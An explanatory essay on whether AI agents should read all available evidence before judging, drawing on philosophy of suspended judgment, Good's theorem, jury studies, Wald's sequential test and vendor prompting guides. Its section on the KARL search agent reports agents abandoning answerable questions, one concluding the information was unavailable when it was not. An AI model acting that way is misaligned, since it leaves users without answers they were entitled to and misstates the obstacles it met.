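# Should AI agents withhold judgment until all available evidence has been read?

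## What it means to withhold judgment while reading

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file reader or a search engine, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Companies give agents questions whose answers are spread across many documents. The agent reads these documents one after another, so for most of the task it has seen only some of the evidence. Jurors and doctors are often in the same position, and they are usually advised to keep an open mind until all the evidence is in. Whether that advice suits an agent depends on what counts as "all the evidence" and on what keeping an open mind would mean for a language model.

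### How an agent reads

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle step by step for developers who build agents on its model Claude. The model receives a prompt and a list of the tools it may use. It replies with text, a request for one or more tool calls, or both. The harness, which is the software around the model that runs its tools and limits its actions, carries out the calls and returns the results to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and that reply is the final answer.

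This basic loop doesn't check whether the agent has opened every relevant file. The agent stops reading by answering, and its stopping rule is the condition for doing so. Unless a developer specifies one, the rule is whatever habit the model picked up in training.

What the agent reads accumulates in its context, the text a model uses to produce its next words. When the context nears its maximum size, Anthropic's harness replaces the older history with a summary and keeps the latest exchanges and the key decisions. The agent may then have only a line or two left of a document it read early in the run, but still have its full conclusion from that document. Even below the limit, according to Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, models recall the contents of their context less accurately as it grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

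The other constraint is the budget. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes it for an agent that answers questions with a search engine. The agent's state is (*h*, *b*), where *h* is the context so far and *b* is the number of searches left. At each step it can reason, search or answer. Searching lowers *b* by one, reasoning does not, and answering ends the episode. Once *b* reaches zero, the agent can still reason, but only about what it has already read. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) also counts the tokens (word fragments) that the model writes, so reasoning uses up the budget too. Anthropic's harness lets developers cap the number of turns or the money spent. A run that hits either cap ends in an error, so an agent that tries to read everything may never give a final answer.

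### A refund claim, and two questions about it

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to approve or reject refund claims. A customer requests a refund of the $240 she paid for an espresso machine that she says arrived cracked. Her claim file holds six documents: her letter, a photograph of the damage, the order record, the shop's refund policy, the courier's delivery note, and a report by the warehouse staff who inspected the machine after she returned it. The agent has opened the letter and the photograph, and both support her claim.

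If asked for an answer at this point, the agent would approve. An agent's verdict is the answer it gives, or would give if asked now. Its credence is its degree of confidence that something is true, expressed as a probability. Suppose its credence that the claim is genuine is 0.8. Four documents remain unopened, and the inspectors may have found that the machine's serial number does not match the order.

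Whether the agent should withhold judgment until it has read the rest involves two questions. Must it read everything before it answers, and must it hold no view while it reads? It could do either without the other. It might decide to approve the claim when it sees the photograph, and still open the other four files. Or it might hold no view until it finds a clause in the refund policy that rules the claim out, then reject the claim without opening the courier's note or the inspectors' report.

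Three policies for such an agent differ in how much it reads and when it forms a view. An agent that reads everything before judging forms no view until it has finished. An agent that stops when the evidence is sufficient need not read everything, but it can hardly avoid having some view, since it must keep a running estimate to notice when it has enough. An agent that judges provisionally and revises holds a view from early on. It may or may not read to the end, but its early verdict must remain open to change.

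### What counts as available

"All available evidence" can mean what is already in the context, what the agent could retrieve within its budget, or what exists somewhere. For the refund agent, the context holds the letter and the photograph. The four unopened files are retrievable. The courier's own memory of the delivery and a neighbour's doorbell video exist, but no tool call will fetch them. If "available" means "in the context", the agent has complied before it starts; if it means "existing somewhere", no agent ever will. So the useful meaning is what the agent could read within its permissions and budget, including what it has not opened. (The philosophers' principle of total evidence, that a judgment should rest on all the evidence one has, leaves a similar question about the word "has".)

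An agent's context can contain much less evidence than the agent could retrieve. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tests Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a standard loop of reasoning and tool calls. The agent made 13.77 searches on average when allowed up to 30, and 14.24 when allowed up to 100. Accuracy barely changed. With the larger budget, the agent stopped at a plausible answer with about 86 searches unused. The count alone doesn't show whether those searches would have found anything that mattered.

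An agent can finish reading a folder of six files, but on the open web every search can lead to another, so "all available evidence" means only as much as the agent's budget allows it to read.

### Four things that suspended judgment is not

To suspend judgment is to consider a question while deliberately settling on no answer yet. It differs from ignorance because it requires some attitude to the question. Before the refund claim reaches the agent, the agent has no belief for or against the refund, but it has not suspended judgment. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, makes this point with a remark borrowed from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood that rocks and numbers lack beliefs too.

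Withholding judgment is also different from having a middling credence. *Being Neutral*, by McGrath, gives a clear example, taken from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. You have had suspicious spots on your skin several times, and every test has come back negative. Now there are new spots. You have good but not conclusive reason to think them harmless, and your doctor orders a test that will settle the matter in a few days. The coming result is a good reason to put off judgment, but no reason to lower your confidence towards one half. The refund agent is in the same position, except that its better evidence is one tool call away. Its credence of 0.8 rests on the letter and the photograph and should stay there for now, while the unopened inspection report is a reason to hold back the verdict. Conversely, an agent that has read all six files and still has a credence of 0.5 is what McGrath calls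 agnostic, and it has no more evidence to wait for.

McGrath goes further and suggests that a person can suspend judgment about a claim without having any degree of confidence in it. A juror might obey the judge's instruction to wait for all the evidence by putting the defendant's guilt out of her mind. She might still be disposed to bet a certain way if pressed, but McGrath takes that to reveal an attitude she would form, not one she already has. Similarly, in an experiment on models, a researcher who interrupts an agent halfway and asks for its verdict will get one, but the agent may have formed it only in response to the question.

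Abstention means declining to give an answer, whatever the model's internal state. An agent reviewing a payment can reply that it is unable to decide even while its internal activations lean heavily towards approval. Researchers look for such leanings with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from those activations. Suspending judgment also differs from delaying action. The agent may have reached a decision but hold the payment until Monday, or it may pay today to meet a deadline while still undecided.

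### Suspending and inquiring

Friedman claims that one suspends judgment on a question if and only if one is inquiring into it. She uses "inquiring" to mean a state of mind in which one aims to settle the question and is sensitive to information that bears on it. A detective and a trash collector may pick up the same objects at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime.

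Friedman argues that people who inquire into a question also suspend judgment about it. You can know that your keys are in your tennis bag and still spend twenty minutes wondering where they are, but something has gone wrong if you do. Her explanation for what is odd here is that wondering always involves suspended judgment, which conflicts with the belief that comes with knowledge. She also argues the converse, that people who suspend judgment about a question are inquiring into it, though she admits this case is more speculative. Part of it is that the two attitudes often become inappropriate together. Once you learn that Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari, it makes no sense to inquire or suspend judgment about what colour it was.

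If she is right, a refund agent that opens the courier's note to find out whether the claim is sound has already suspended judgment and doesn't need to be told to. An agent that decided to approve the refund when it saw the photograph, and opens the remaining files because its prompt requires it, is like the trash collector. Both agents' tool-call logs would look the same.

Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, rejects the claim in both directions. Intending to run a marathon in under an hour clashes with knowing that the world record is over two, yet nobody explains this clash by saying that the intention includes a further attitude. There seems to be no more reason to say that wondering includes one because it clashes with knowing the answer. It also sounds far less strange to say that Ada believes her flight will be delayed and is investigating whether it will be than to say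 that she believes it and suspends judgment about it. If belief is compatible with inquiry but not with suspension, inquiry does not require suspension. Masny also thinks that Friedman's reasoning proves too much, because it would show equally well that every inquirer is curious. His counterexample is a mildly depressed police detective, thirty years in the job, who works conscientiously to find a bicycle thief but does not care who it is.

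Masny's point about belief is the one that bears on agents. An agent could believe that the claim is genuine and still read the inspection report to check, prepared to be wrong. That looks like honest inquiry. If it is, an agent can read fairly while holding a view, and the demand that it hold none needs another justification.

Masny tentatively proposes an alternative to Friedman's account: a person suspends judgment when she neither believes nor disbelieves the claim, believes that she does neither, and intends to judge. Masny includes the intention to explain what is wrong when another version of Ada, who has no belief about her flight, hears an official announcement of an hour-long repair and still claims to suspend judgment. By the same standard, an agent is not being careful if it has read about a mismatched serial number, has no contrary evidence, and still calls the matter open. The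 requirement of a belief about one's own beliefs is harder to apply to a model, because its description of its own state may be wrong.

McGrath thinks that suspending judgment is simply putting it off. One doesn't judge now because one aims to judge later, or when some condition holds, much as a child leaves her cake because she is saving it. On this account, a baseball umpire trying to call a pitch this instant is inquiring without suspending judgment, and so is the refund agent once it has read the last file and is weighing the case. It also follows that an expected loss of evidence can be a reason to judge now, as when the only record of an event is about to be destroyed. An agent whose context is nearly full has a milder reason of the same kind, because once the context is summarized, it will have less detail from the customer's letter than it has now.

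McGrath imagines someone who fears jumping to a conclusion on thin evidence, so he makes himself lose interest in the question until better evidence arrives next week. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, replies that a person with no interest left is no longer suspending judgment and has returned to the null state, where one merely lacks a belief. In practice, an agent whose instructions keep the refund question out of its reasoning until the last file may read the earlier files badly. For example, a line in a delivery note about the box being undamaged at the door is easy to overlook unless the agent is already asking when the machine cracked.

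### Three ways of committing to indecision

Some of this disagreement may come from using one word for several things. In *Committing to Indecision*, Wagner (2024) treats suspending judgment as an act of commitment, distinct from not having decided yet, and describes three forms of it.

Agnes, a physicist, has spent decades studying what happened before the Big Bang and concludes that science will never establish it. This is agnostic suspension, in which the inquirer treats indecision as the result of the inquiry and closes the question. The refund agent would do the same if it read all six files, found the courier's note and the inspection report impossible to reconcile, and passed the claim to a human as undecidable.

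Withholding judgment until all available evidence has been read is a case of what Wagner calls precautionary suspension, which means staying undecided until a condition fixed in advance is met and being ready to resist any inclination to judge sooner. For example, a juror who feels inclined to convict after hearing the first of four eyewitnesses might commit to staying undecided until all four have testified.

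In hypothetical suspension, a person keeps a belief but reasons as if undecided about it. Luke, a lay judge, does this after hearing an incriminating tape that turns out to be inadmissible. He still believes what he heard, but he doesn't rely on it when reasoning about the defendant's guilt. The refund agent would need to do the same if the customer mentioned in her letter that she had shopped there for years and the policy forbade considering that. Wagner also counts ordinary double-checking as hypothetical suspension, as when Richard believes that his film starts at eight but checks the programme anyway. An agent could likewise keep its decision to approve the refund and read the other four files as if it were undecided. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can stop a conclusion in its context from influencing how it reads what comes next.

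Jane waits because she knows that the order in which people hear evidence can affect their verdict. An order effect is a change in verdict caused only by the order in which the same evidence appears. Primacy is an order effect that favours the earliest material, as when the letter outweighs the inspection report because the agent read the letter first. Recency is an order effect that favours the latest material. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer or value one meets, as when an agent that has read "$240" awards a partial refund too near that figure. Premature commitment is settling on a judgment early in a way that prevents revisions later evidence would justify.

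In Wagner's view, awareness of such biases can count as evidence about one's own reliability, strong enough to offset what the first witness said. Her argument therefore applies to an agent only to the extent that it has these biases. An agent that reached the same verdict whatever the order of the evidence, and revised it whenever it should, would have much less need of Jane's precaution. Wagner also holds that Jane ought not to keep her commitment if very strong evidence arrives before the last witness. Similarly, if the refund agent's third file shows that the shop repaid this customer in full last week, the agent can decide without reading the courier's note.

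## The case for reading everything before judging

An agent that settles the espresso-machine claim from the letter and the photograph leaves four files unopened, any of which might have changed its answer. The case for opening them first rests on two principles. An agent should base its verdict on all the evidence it has, and it should get more evidence before acting if doing so uses no time or other resources. Philosophers took decades to find an argument for these principles, obvious as they sound, and it holds only under certain conditions.

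### Total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap turned the first principle into a rule that anyone calculating a probability should take into account all the evidence currently available to them. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked what could justify this rule. He was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse. The probability that it wins has one value relative to the news that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to that news plus everything else you know about the race. On the logical view both figures are correct. Anyone would rather bet using the second, but the logical view gives no reason to prefer it.

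The refund agent could face the same puzzle. Its credence of 0.8 is right given the letter and the photograph. If the inspectors' report is also in its context, why is it wrong for the agent to keep using 0.8?

I. J. Good, a British statistician, answered Ayer's question in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He proved that you can expect to decide at least as well with extra evidence as without it. Ayer had asked about evidence one already has, and Good's proof is about making a new observation, but Good replied that consulting your own records is also an observation. The argument therefore applies to an agent rereading its context as well as to one opening a new file.

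Others had reached the result before I. J. Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s in two manuscript pages that stayed unpublished for decades, and L. J. Savage proved one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, was the first to publish one, in 1931. She imagined a playing card from a full pack lying face down, so the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then you notice a mark on its back, and you know that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. Hosiasson explained why one-fifth is the better guide by comparing two people who make the same series of bets, one knowing more than the other. The better-informed bettor's expected gains are never smaller. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks the real advance made by Hosiasson, Ramsey and Good was to define the value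 of evidence by the decisions it leads to.

### The refund calculation and the proof

A refund agent slightly less trusting than before might have a credence of 0.7 that the claim is valid. Approving a valid claim is worth +10 to the shop, approving an invalid one is worth −30, and rejecting is worth 0 either way. The expected value of an act is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Approving now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the agent should reject the claim, which has an expected value of 0.

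The courier's delivery note is still unread. Suppose it would support the claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is valid and 0.2 if it is not. There are four possible combinations:

| | Claim valid | Claim invalid | Better act | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note supports the claim | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Approve | 0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 30 = 4.5 |
| Note does not support it | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Reject | 0 |

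Reading the note first raises the expected value from 0 to 4.5. The more trusting agent, with a credence of 0.8, would approve straight away, with an expected value of 2. Reading the note first would raise that to 6.

The general proof takes a few lines. Let *a* be an act, *s* a possible state of the world and *e* a possible result of reading, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the payoff of the act in that state. Define

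*f*(*a*, *e*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* and *e*) × *u*(*a*, *s*),

which is what act *a* contributes to expected value in the cases where the agent reads *e*. An agent that decides now must choose one act for every *e*, so the best it can expect is maxₐ Σₑ *f*(*a*, *e*). An agent that reads first can choose a separate act for each *e*, so it can expect Σₑ maxₐ *f*(*a*, *e*). Let *a*\* be the best single act. For each *e*, the maximum of *f*(*a*, *e*) is at least *f*(*a*\*, *e*). Adding these up over every *e* gives

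Σₑ maxₐ *f*(*a*, *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *f*(*a*, *e*).

The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent reads. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing tax rates to maximize total income. Choosing the best rates for each state separately can't do worse than imposing the same rates on the whole country.

Reading the note improves the agent's result on average, but not every time. There is a 6% chance that the note supports an invalid claim and the agent pays it, which it would not have done without reading the note. A similar theorem holds for agents that only answer questions. Pettigrew credits Graham Oddie with showing in 1997 that gathering free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's credences.

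### What the proof assumes

Evidence is "free" only if gathering it uses no resources, including time, and forgoes no opportunities. Ahmed and Salow point out that Good did not advise anyone to have every accountant check their tax return. Reading six short files is nearly free for an agent, but a long web search is not, because each query uses up budget.

The case for reading everything first also requires that gathering evidence not change the facts being checked. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Opening a file doesn't change the facts in this way, but some tool calls do. For example, an agent that checks whether a single-use voucher works by redeeming it uses up the voucher.

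The remaining assumption is that the agent updates by conditionalization, which means that its new credence in a claim equals its old credence in that claim conditional on what it has just learned. If the delivery note supports the refund, the agent's credence should move from 0.7 to 0.63 / 0.69, or about 0.91. Skyrms adds that the agent must be certain beforehand that it will update this way and then choose the best act. His counterexamples are a prisoner about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of what he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. If the refund agent approved when the delivery note counted against the claim and rejected when it counted in favour, its expected value would be 0.07 × 10 − 0.24 × 30 = −6.5. It would do better not to read the note, and an agent that reads the note but ignores it gains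 nothing from reading it.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that covers evidence too vague to make any statement certain, such as a glimpse in bad light. Skyrms then reduces the requirement to a kind of trust in one's future opinion: on the supposition that my final credence will be 0.9, my credence now should be 0.9. For a language model, this is the assumption most open to doubt. If a model gives too much weight to whatever it read last, its final credence will depend partly on which file came last, and it should not take a final 0.9 at face value. Reading more could then make its decisions worse, even if the reading took no time or compute.

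### Where free evidence can hurt

There are also cases where a careful reasoner might do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand that can point to any of 60 positions. You can read it only to within one position, so if the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, you should take neither. If you look and the hand is at 53, two of the three possible positions are even, so you bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you bet on odd and lose. You can work this out in advance, so you should refuse to look.

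Good's proof fails here because it assumes that the possible results of looking exclude one another, and these results overlap. You could infer that the hand is at 52 if you knew that your evidence was exactly "51, 52 or 53", but Ahmed and Salow argue that you can receive evidence without knowing precisely what it is. They concede that the example depends on how vague the glimpse is, since looking does no harm if at least half your credence goes to the true position. An agent reading a blurred serial number could face a similar problem, provided it cannot tell how blurred its reading is.

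Their other case concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles the gambles, and before choosing you can find out for free whether the number is among the 89 for which both options pay nothing in the first pair and $1 million in the second. If it isn't, both pairs come down to the same choice, between a certain $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. You will then have the same preference in both, so in one of them you will be willing to take the option you now reject. Expected utility theory, on which Good relied, counts these preferences as irrational. Ahmed and Salow argue only that it isn't obvious whether they are.

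Skyrms finds another failure in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be if you learned you had done it. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in an opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. The evidential theorist takes only the opaque box. He declines a free look inside it before choosing, because he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and that would be a sign that the million isn't there.

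Good's theorem can also fail for imprecise credences, which are ranges instead of single numbers, as Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). Suppose that in the refund case the agent's credence that the claim is valid is exactly 0.8, so it would approve for an expected 2. The delivery note contains only the letter A or B. One letter means "damaged in transit" and the other "intact", but the agent has no idea which is which, so its credence about that covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Whichever letter it reads, its credence in the claim then covers the whole range too. If it approves only when approval is the better choice across the whole range, it will reject the claim and lose the expected 2. Bradley and Steele prefer decision theories that at most permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require the agent to avoid it.

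None of this is much of a problem for a folder of legible documents. Still, Ahmed and Salow offer a safer principle, that you should make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever doing so takes no extra time, effort or money, even if you don't learn the answer yourself. For example, a shop whose agent misreads long numbers could have the harness compare the two serial numbers and block the refund if they differ. Being able to plan this way can't leave you worse off than making a fixed choice, because you can still plan to do the same thing whatever the answer is.

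### Final decisions and interim views

Good compared acting before reading the evidence with acting after reading it. He did not show that an agent should have no view in the meantime. In the refund calculation, the agent starts with a credence of 0.7 and would reject the claim if asked. It then reads the note and approves the claim if the note supports it. An agent that formed no view until it had read the note would have the same expected value, 4.5.

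The theorem supports reading evidence when doing so takes no time or other resources, but it doesn't show that the agent should finish reading before forming a verdict. Showing that would require evidence that early verdicts distort how the agent reads or weighs what comes later. Courts have long assumed that people are affected this way.

### What judges tell jurors

In American federal civil trials, judges who use the Ninth Circuit's model instruction *1.15 Conduct of the Jury* tell jurors to "keep an open mind throughout the trial" and not to decide on a verdict until they have finished deliberating. Judges also traditionally forbid jurors to discuss the case with one another before deliberations begin, partly for fear that someone who voices an opinion will stick to it. Arizona lifted that ban for civil trials in 1995. Jurors there may discuss the evidence during breaks if all of them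 are in the jury room, but the judge still warns them that deciding before they have heard everything would be "unfair and unwise".

A field experiment accompanied the reform. *Speaking rights* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, 2002) reports on 161 civil trials that the courts randomly assigned either to allow discussion (85) or to forbid it (76). Afterwards the jurors filled in questionnaires about when they had begun to lean towards one side. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. About a third in each said they were leaning by the end of the plaintiff's evidence, before the defence had presented its own, and more than three quarters said they were leaning before deliberations began. Only 2.4% of those allowed to talk and 4.0% of the others said they had never changed direction. Verdicts matched the judge's view of the evidence in 82% of the trials with discussion and 86% of those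 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Both groups were told to reserve judgment, so the experiment tests the effect of discussion, not of the instruction. The results suggest that the instruction doesn't stop people from forming views, but jurors were recalling their states of mind after the verdict, which is weak evidence of when they formed those views.

For *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials* (2003), Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues videotaped 50 juries in Tucson, with the Arizona Supreme Court's permission, during both breaks and deliberations. Of the 35 juries that were allowed to discuss the case before deliberations and had a chance to, 22 included at least one juror who said during that period what the verdict or damages should be, or asked the others to. The researchers found no such remarks in the 13 juries under the traditional ban on discussion, apart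 from one jury that a bailiff had mistakenly told to begin deliberating. The jurors who stayed silent may still have formed opinions.

Early remarks about liability favoured the defence more often than the plaintiff (89 to 34), although critics of the reform had expected early talk to help the plaintiff, whose case comes first. Plaintiffs won about as often with discussion (64%) as without (67%). In 11 of 20 cases where jurors had spoken early about liability, at least one of them had changed position by the final vote.

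Less reassuringly, judges disagreed with the jury in 4 of the 10 cases with nine or more early verdict remarks, but in only 1 of the 22 cases with fewer. These numbers are small, and the judges rated two of the four cases as evenly balanced, so close evidence may explain part of the disagreement. In the other two, the jurors seem to have assumed that a plaintiff who was partly to blame could recover nothing. They learned otherwise only from the closing arguments and the judge's final instructions. Diamond and colleagues suggest telling jurors the rule at the start. Similarly, an agent that reads the refund policy last may have judged five documents by the wrong standard.

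A later laboratory experiment did find a bias. Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung (2018) let some mock juries discuss the case between the plaintiff's evidence and the defence's, according to a summary in Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*. The share of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that had this discussion and juries that did not. Jurors who had the discussion gave more weight to the evidence that came after it, apparently because they treated the earlier evidence as already covered. Kerr and Jung think the field studies missed this bias because the stronger evidence for either side may come early or late in real trials, so the effect could cancel out across many cases. An agent that summarizes its findings after reading three files might discount those files in the same way when it decides.

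## The case for stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Good's theorem supports reading more only when reading uses no resources, which is rarely true for an agent. Each document takes time to fetch and money to process. It also takes up room in the context, which models use less accurately as it fills. On the open web, an agent told to read everything relevant would never finish. Above all, many documents could not change the decision whatever they contained. If the refund agent already has enough evidence to approve the espresso-machine claim, opening the remaining files delays the customer's refund without benefiting the shop.

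The money is a small part of this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading a 3,000-token report once costs 2.4 cents. A shop with 100,000 claims a year would spend $2,400 on that one kind of file. The model also processes its context again at every later step, though much more cheaply. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* states that rereading stored text on the previous version of the model costs 2.5% of the normal input price. The loss of accuracy may matter more, since Anthropic bases most of its advice to users of Claude Code, its coding agent, on that one constraint.

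### Reading as a sequence of decisions

Pettigrew gives the everyday version of the rule: check the weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella, provided it doesn't take too long. To make "too long" exact, let *p* be the refund agent's credence that the claim is valid, and let *c* be the cost of opening the next document, in the same units as the payoffs. Approving is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) and rejecting is worth 0, so an agent that stops now can expect

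*S*(*p*) = max(0, 40*p* − 30).

If it reads on, it pays *c*, arrives at some new credence *p*′ that it can't predict, and faces the same choice again. The value of its position is therefore

*V*(*p*) = max{ *S*(*p*), *E*[*V*(*p*′)] − *c* },

where *E* is the average over what the document might contain. The agent should continue as long as the second term is the larger. (In a real folder, *V* also depends on which files are left.) A simpler rule looks only one document ahead and continues while the expected gain from the next document exceeds its cost. At a credence of 0.7, for example, reading the courier's delivery note was worth 4.5, so the agent should read it at any lower cost.

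Approving and rejecting are equally good at a credence of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Further evidence is worth most near this point. An agent at 3.1 to 1 would approve if it had to answer now, but one mildly unfavourable document would make it reject. It should therefore have two stopping thresholds, one above 3 to 1 and one below, each far enough away that the remaining evidence is not worth the effort of reading it.

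### Wald's test

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed the classic two-threshold rule during the Second World War. Inspectors usually tested a fixed number of items from a batch before accepting or rejecting it. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the inspector weighs the evidence after each item and stops once it is strong enough to accept or reject the batch.

The test compares two hypotheses, here that the claim is valid and that it is invalid. For each observation, one divides its probability if the claim is valid by its probability if the claim is invalid. This is the likelihood ratio. One multiplies the ratios together as observations come in, accepts the claim when the product reaches an upper threshold *A*, rejects it when the product falls to a lower threshold *B*, and otherwise takes another observation. The thresholds follow from the error rates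 one can tolerate. If α is the chance of approving an invalid claim and β the chance of rejecting a valid one, then approximately

*A* = (1 − β) / α and *B* = β / (1 − α).

Suppose the shop is willing to pay 5% of invalid claims and refuse 10% of valid ones. Then the upper threshold *A* is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and the lower threshold *B* is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. A favourable delivery note has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which is between the thresholds, so the agent keeps reading. A second document of the same strength would bring the product of the ratios to 20.25, and the agent would approve the claim. An unfavourable note has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, which is still slightly above *B*, so the agent would also need more evidence in that case.

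Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that the observations are independent, come from the same known distribution and require the same resources to collect. Items from a production line come close to meeting these assumptions, but a customer's letter and photograph are not independent. If she is lying, both are probably misleading, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would count her word twice. No one has measured how often a given sentence turns up in the delivery notes of dishonest customers, either. An agent can copy the structure of Wald's test, but it will have to guess most of the numbers the test requires.

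### When the next document cannot matter

An agent with a prior credence can convert it to odds and multiply those odds as evidence comes in. The refund agent's 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, and a favourable delivery note multiplies them by 4.5, to 10.5 to 1. Approval needs odds above 3 to 1. Suppose the worst possible order record would halve the odds to 5.25 to 1. The agent would still approve, so the order record has zero decision value, even if reading it is free. In this case, the two sides of Good's inequality are equal.

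A document would reverse the verdict only if it cut the odds by a factor of more than 3.5, which the inspectors' report might do. Suppose inspectors find a mismatched serial number in 1% of valid claims and 40% of invalid ones. A mismatch would cut the odds from 10.5 to about 0.26, and the agent would reject the claim. The agent would find a mismatch only about 4% of the time, but being able to reject those claims raises its expected value from 6.52 to 7.47. It should skip the order record and open the report, as long as opening the report costs less than 0.95.

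However, an agent that looks only one document ahead can stop too early. Suppose the order record and the refund policy could each independently halve the odds that the claim is valid. Neither could change the verdict alone, but together they could, by bringing the odds down to 2.625. If each has a 25% chance of being unfavourable when the claim is valid and a 50% chance when it is not, being able to read both is worth about 0.08, although each on its own is worth nothing. That value is small, but an agent that dismissed unopened files one at a time could leave a large folder unread when the files together would have decided the case.

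A document can also be worth reading because it changes the agent's credence. Halving the odds lowers the credence from 0.91 to 0.84, and by Oddie's theorem the agent can expect reading to make its credence more accurate. The added accuracy matters when the agent has to report a probability, or when someone else will use its answer for a different decision. A fraud team that investigates every claim below 0.9 would want the agent to read the order record.

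### A stopping policy learned from rewards

A developer can let an agent learn when to stop instead of calculating thresholds. *KARL* (2026), by Databricks AI Research, describes a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned rewards. The researchers started with an existing model, GLM 4.5 Air, gave it one tool for searching a document collection, and rewarded it based on its final answers.

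On 87 questions for which every version of the model had found all the necessary documents, accuracy rose from 53% before training to 71% after it. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the original model made an average of 134 searches after it had everything it needed, compared with 56.5 for the trained model. These models had enough evidence but were failing to use it, so more reading was unlikely to help.

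One task was to identify a book and its genre. The original model narrowed the candidates to two books, listed both genres correctly, and chose the wrong book after 69 steps. The trained agent got both the book and the genre right in 7 steps. It could also persist, and on another question it found the answer at step 155, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps, concluding that the information was unavailable.

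A third question had five conditions that the answer had to meet. The original model tried to verify all five and used up its 200 steps without answering. The trained agent answered with one condition unverified, after 57 steps in one attempt and only 7 in another. The Databricks researchers take this as a sign that training produced a flexible policy rather than a fixed rule, so the agent stops when further searches bring little new evidence. But an eightfold difference in steps on the same question could also mean that the policy is erratic.

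The agent sometimes gave up too soon as well. One question required arithmetic on sports statistics, and the documents it had retrieved contained the figures. It kept searching for a page with the total already worked out, then stopped after 13 queries without an answer. The trained agent gave up early more often than the original model, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate short searches with correct answers. Easy questions do end quickly, so rewards for correct answers could easily teach this. (A method called CaRT trains the decision to stop more directly.)

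### What developers tell agents

Most of the prompting advice published by the companies that build the leading models favours stopping once the agent has enough evidence. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* described the model as thorough by default and suggested that developers who wanted less thoroughness tell it to "stop as soon as you can act". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, from spring 2026, is more precise and recommends a retrieval budget, which is a rule for when to stop searching. The agent starts with one broad search and searches again only for a specific reason, such as a missing fact, a document it must read, or a request for exhaustive coverage. Improving the phrasing or adding examples does not justify another search. One sample instruction in the guide is "Use the minimum evidence sufficient to answer correctly, cite it precisely, then stop."

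As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has no such rule for searching. One of its sample prompts warns the model against settling for a partial solution to save time or tokens. Another tells it to rerun passing tests only if there are new changes, failures or unresolved concerns, which roughly matches the rule that a check should be able to change something.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offered the instruction "When you have enough information to act, act." Developers can also limit reading by lowering the effort setting. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that this setting controls how many files the model reads, how many tools it uses, and how long it thinks. But Anthropic warns that at low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 is more likely than its predecessor to answer from memory, and suggests telling it that "familiarity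 is not a reason to skip the search".

The advice is stricter about files the agent has not opened. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes the instruction "Never speculate about code you have not opened" and another to read any file the user mentions before answering. An agent can follow both instructions without reading everything. By the same standard, the refund agent could approve the claim without opening the inspectors' report, but it couldn't tell the customer that the inspectors had found nothing wrong.

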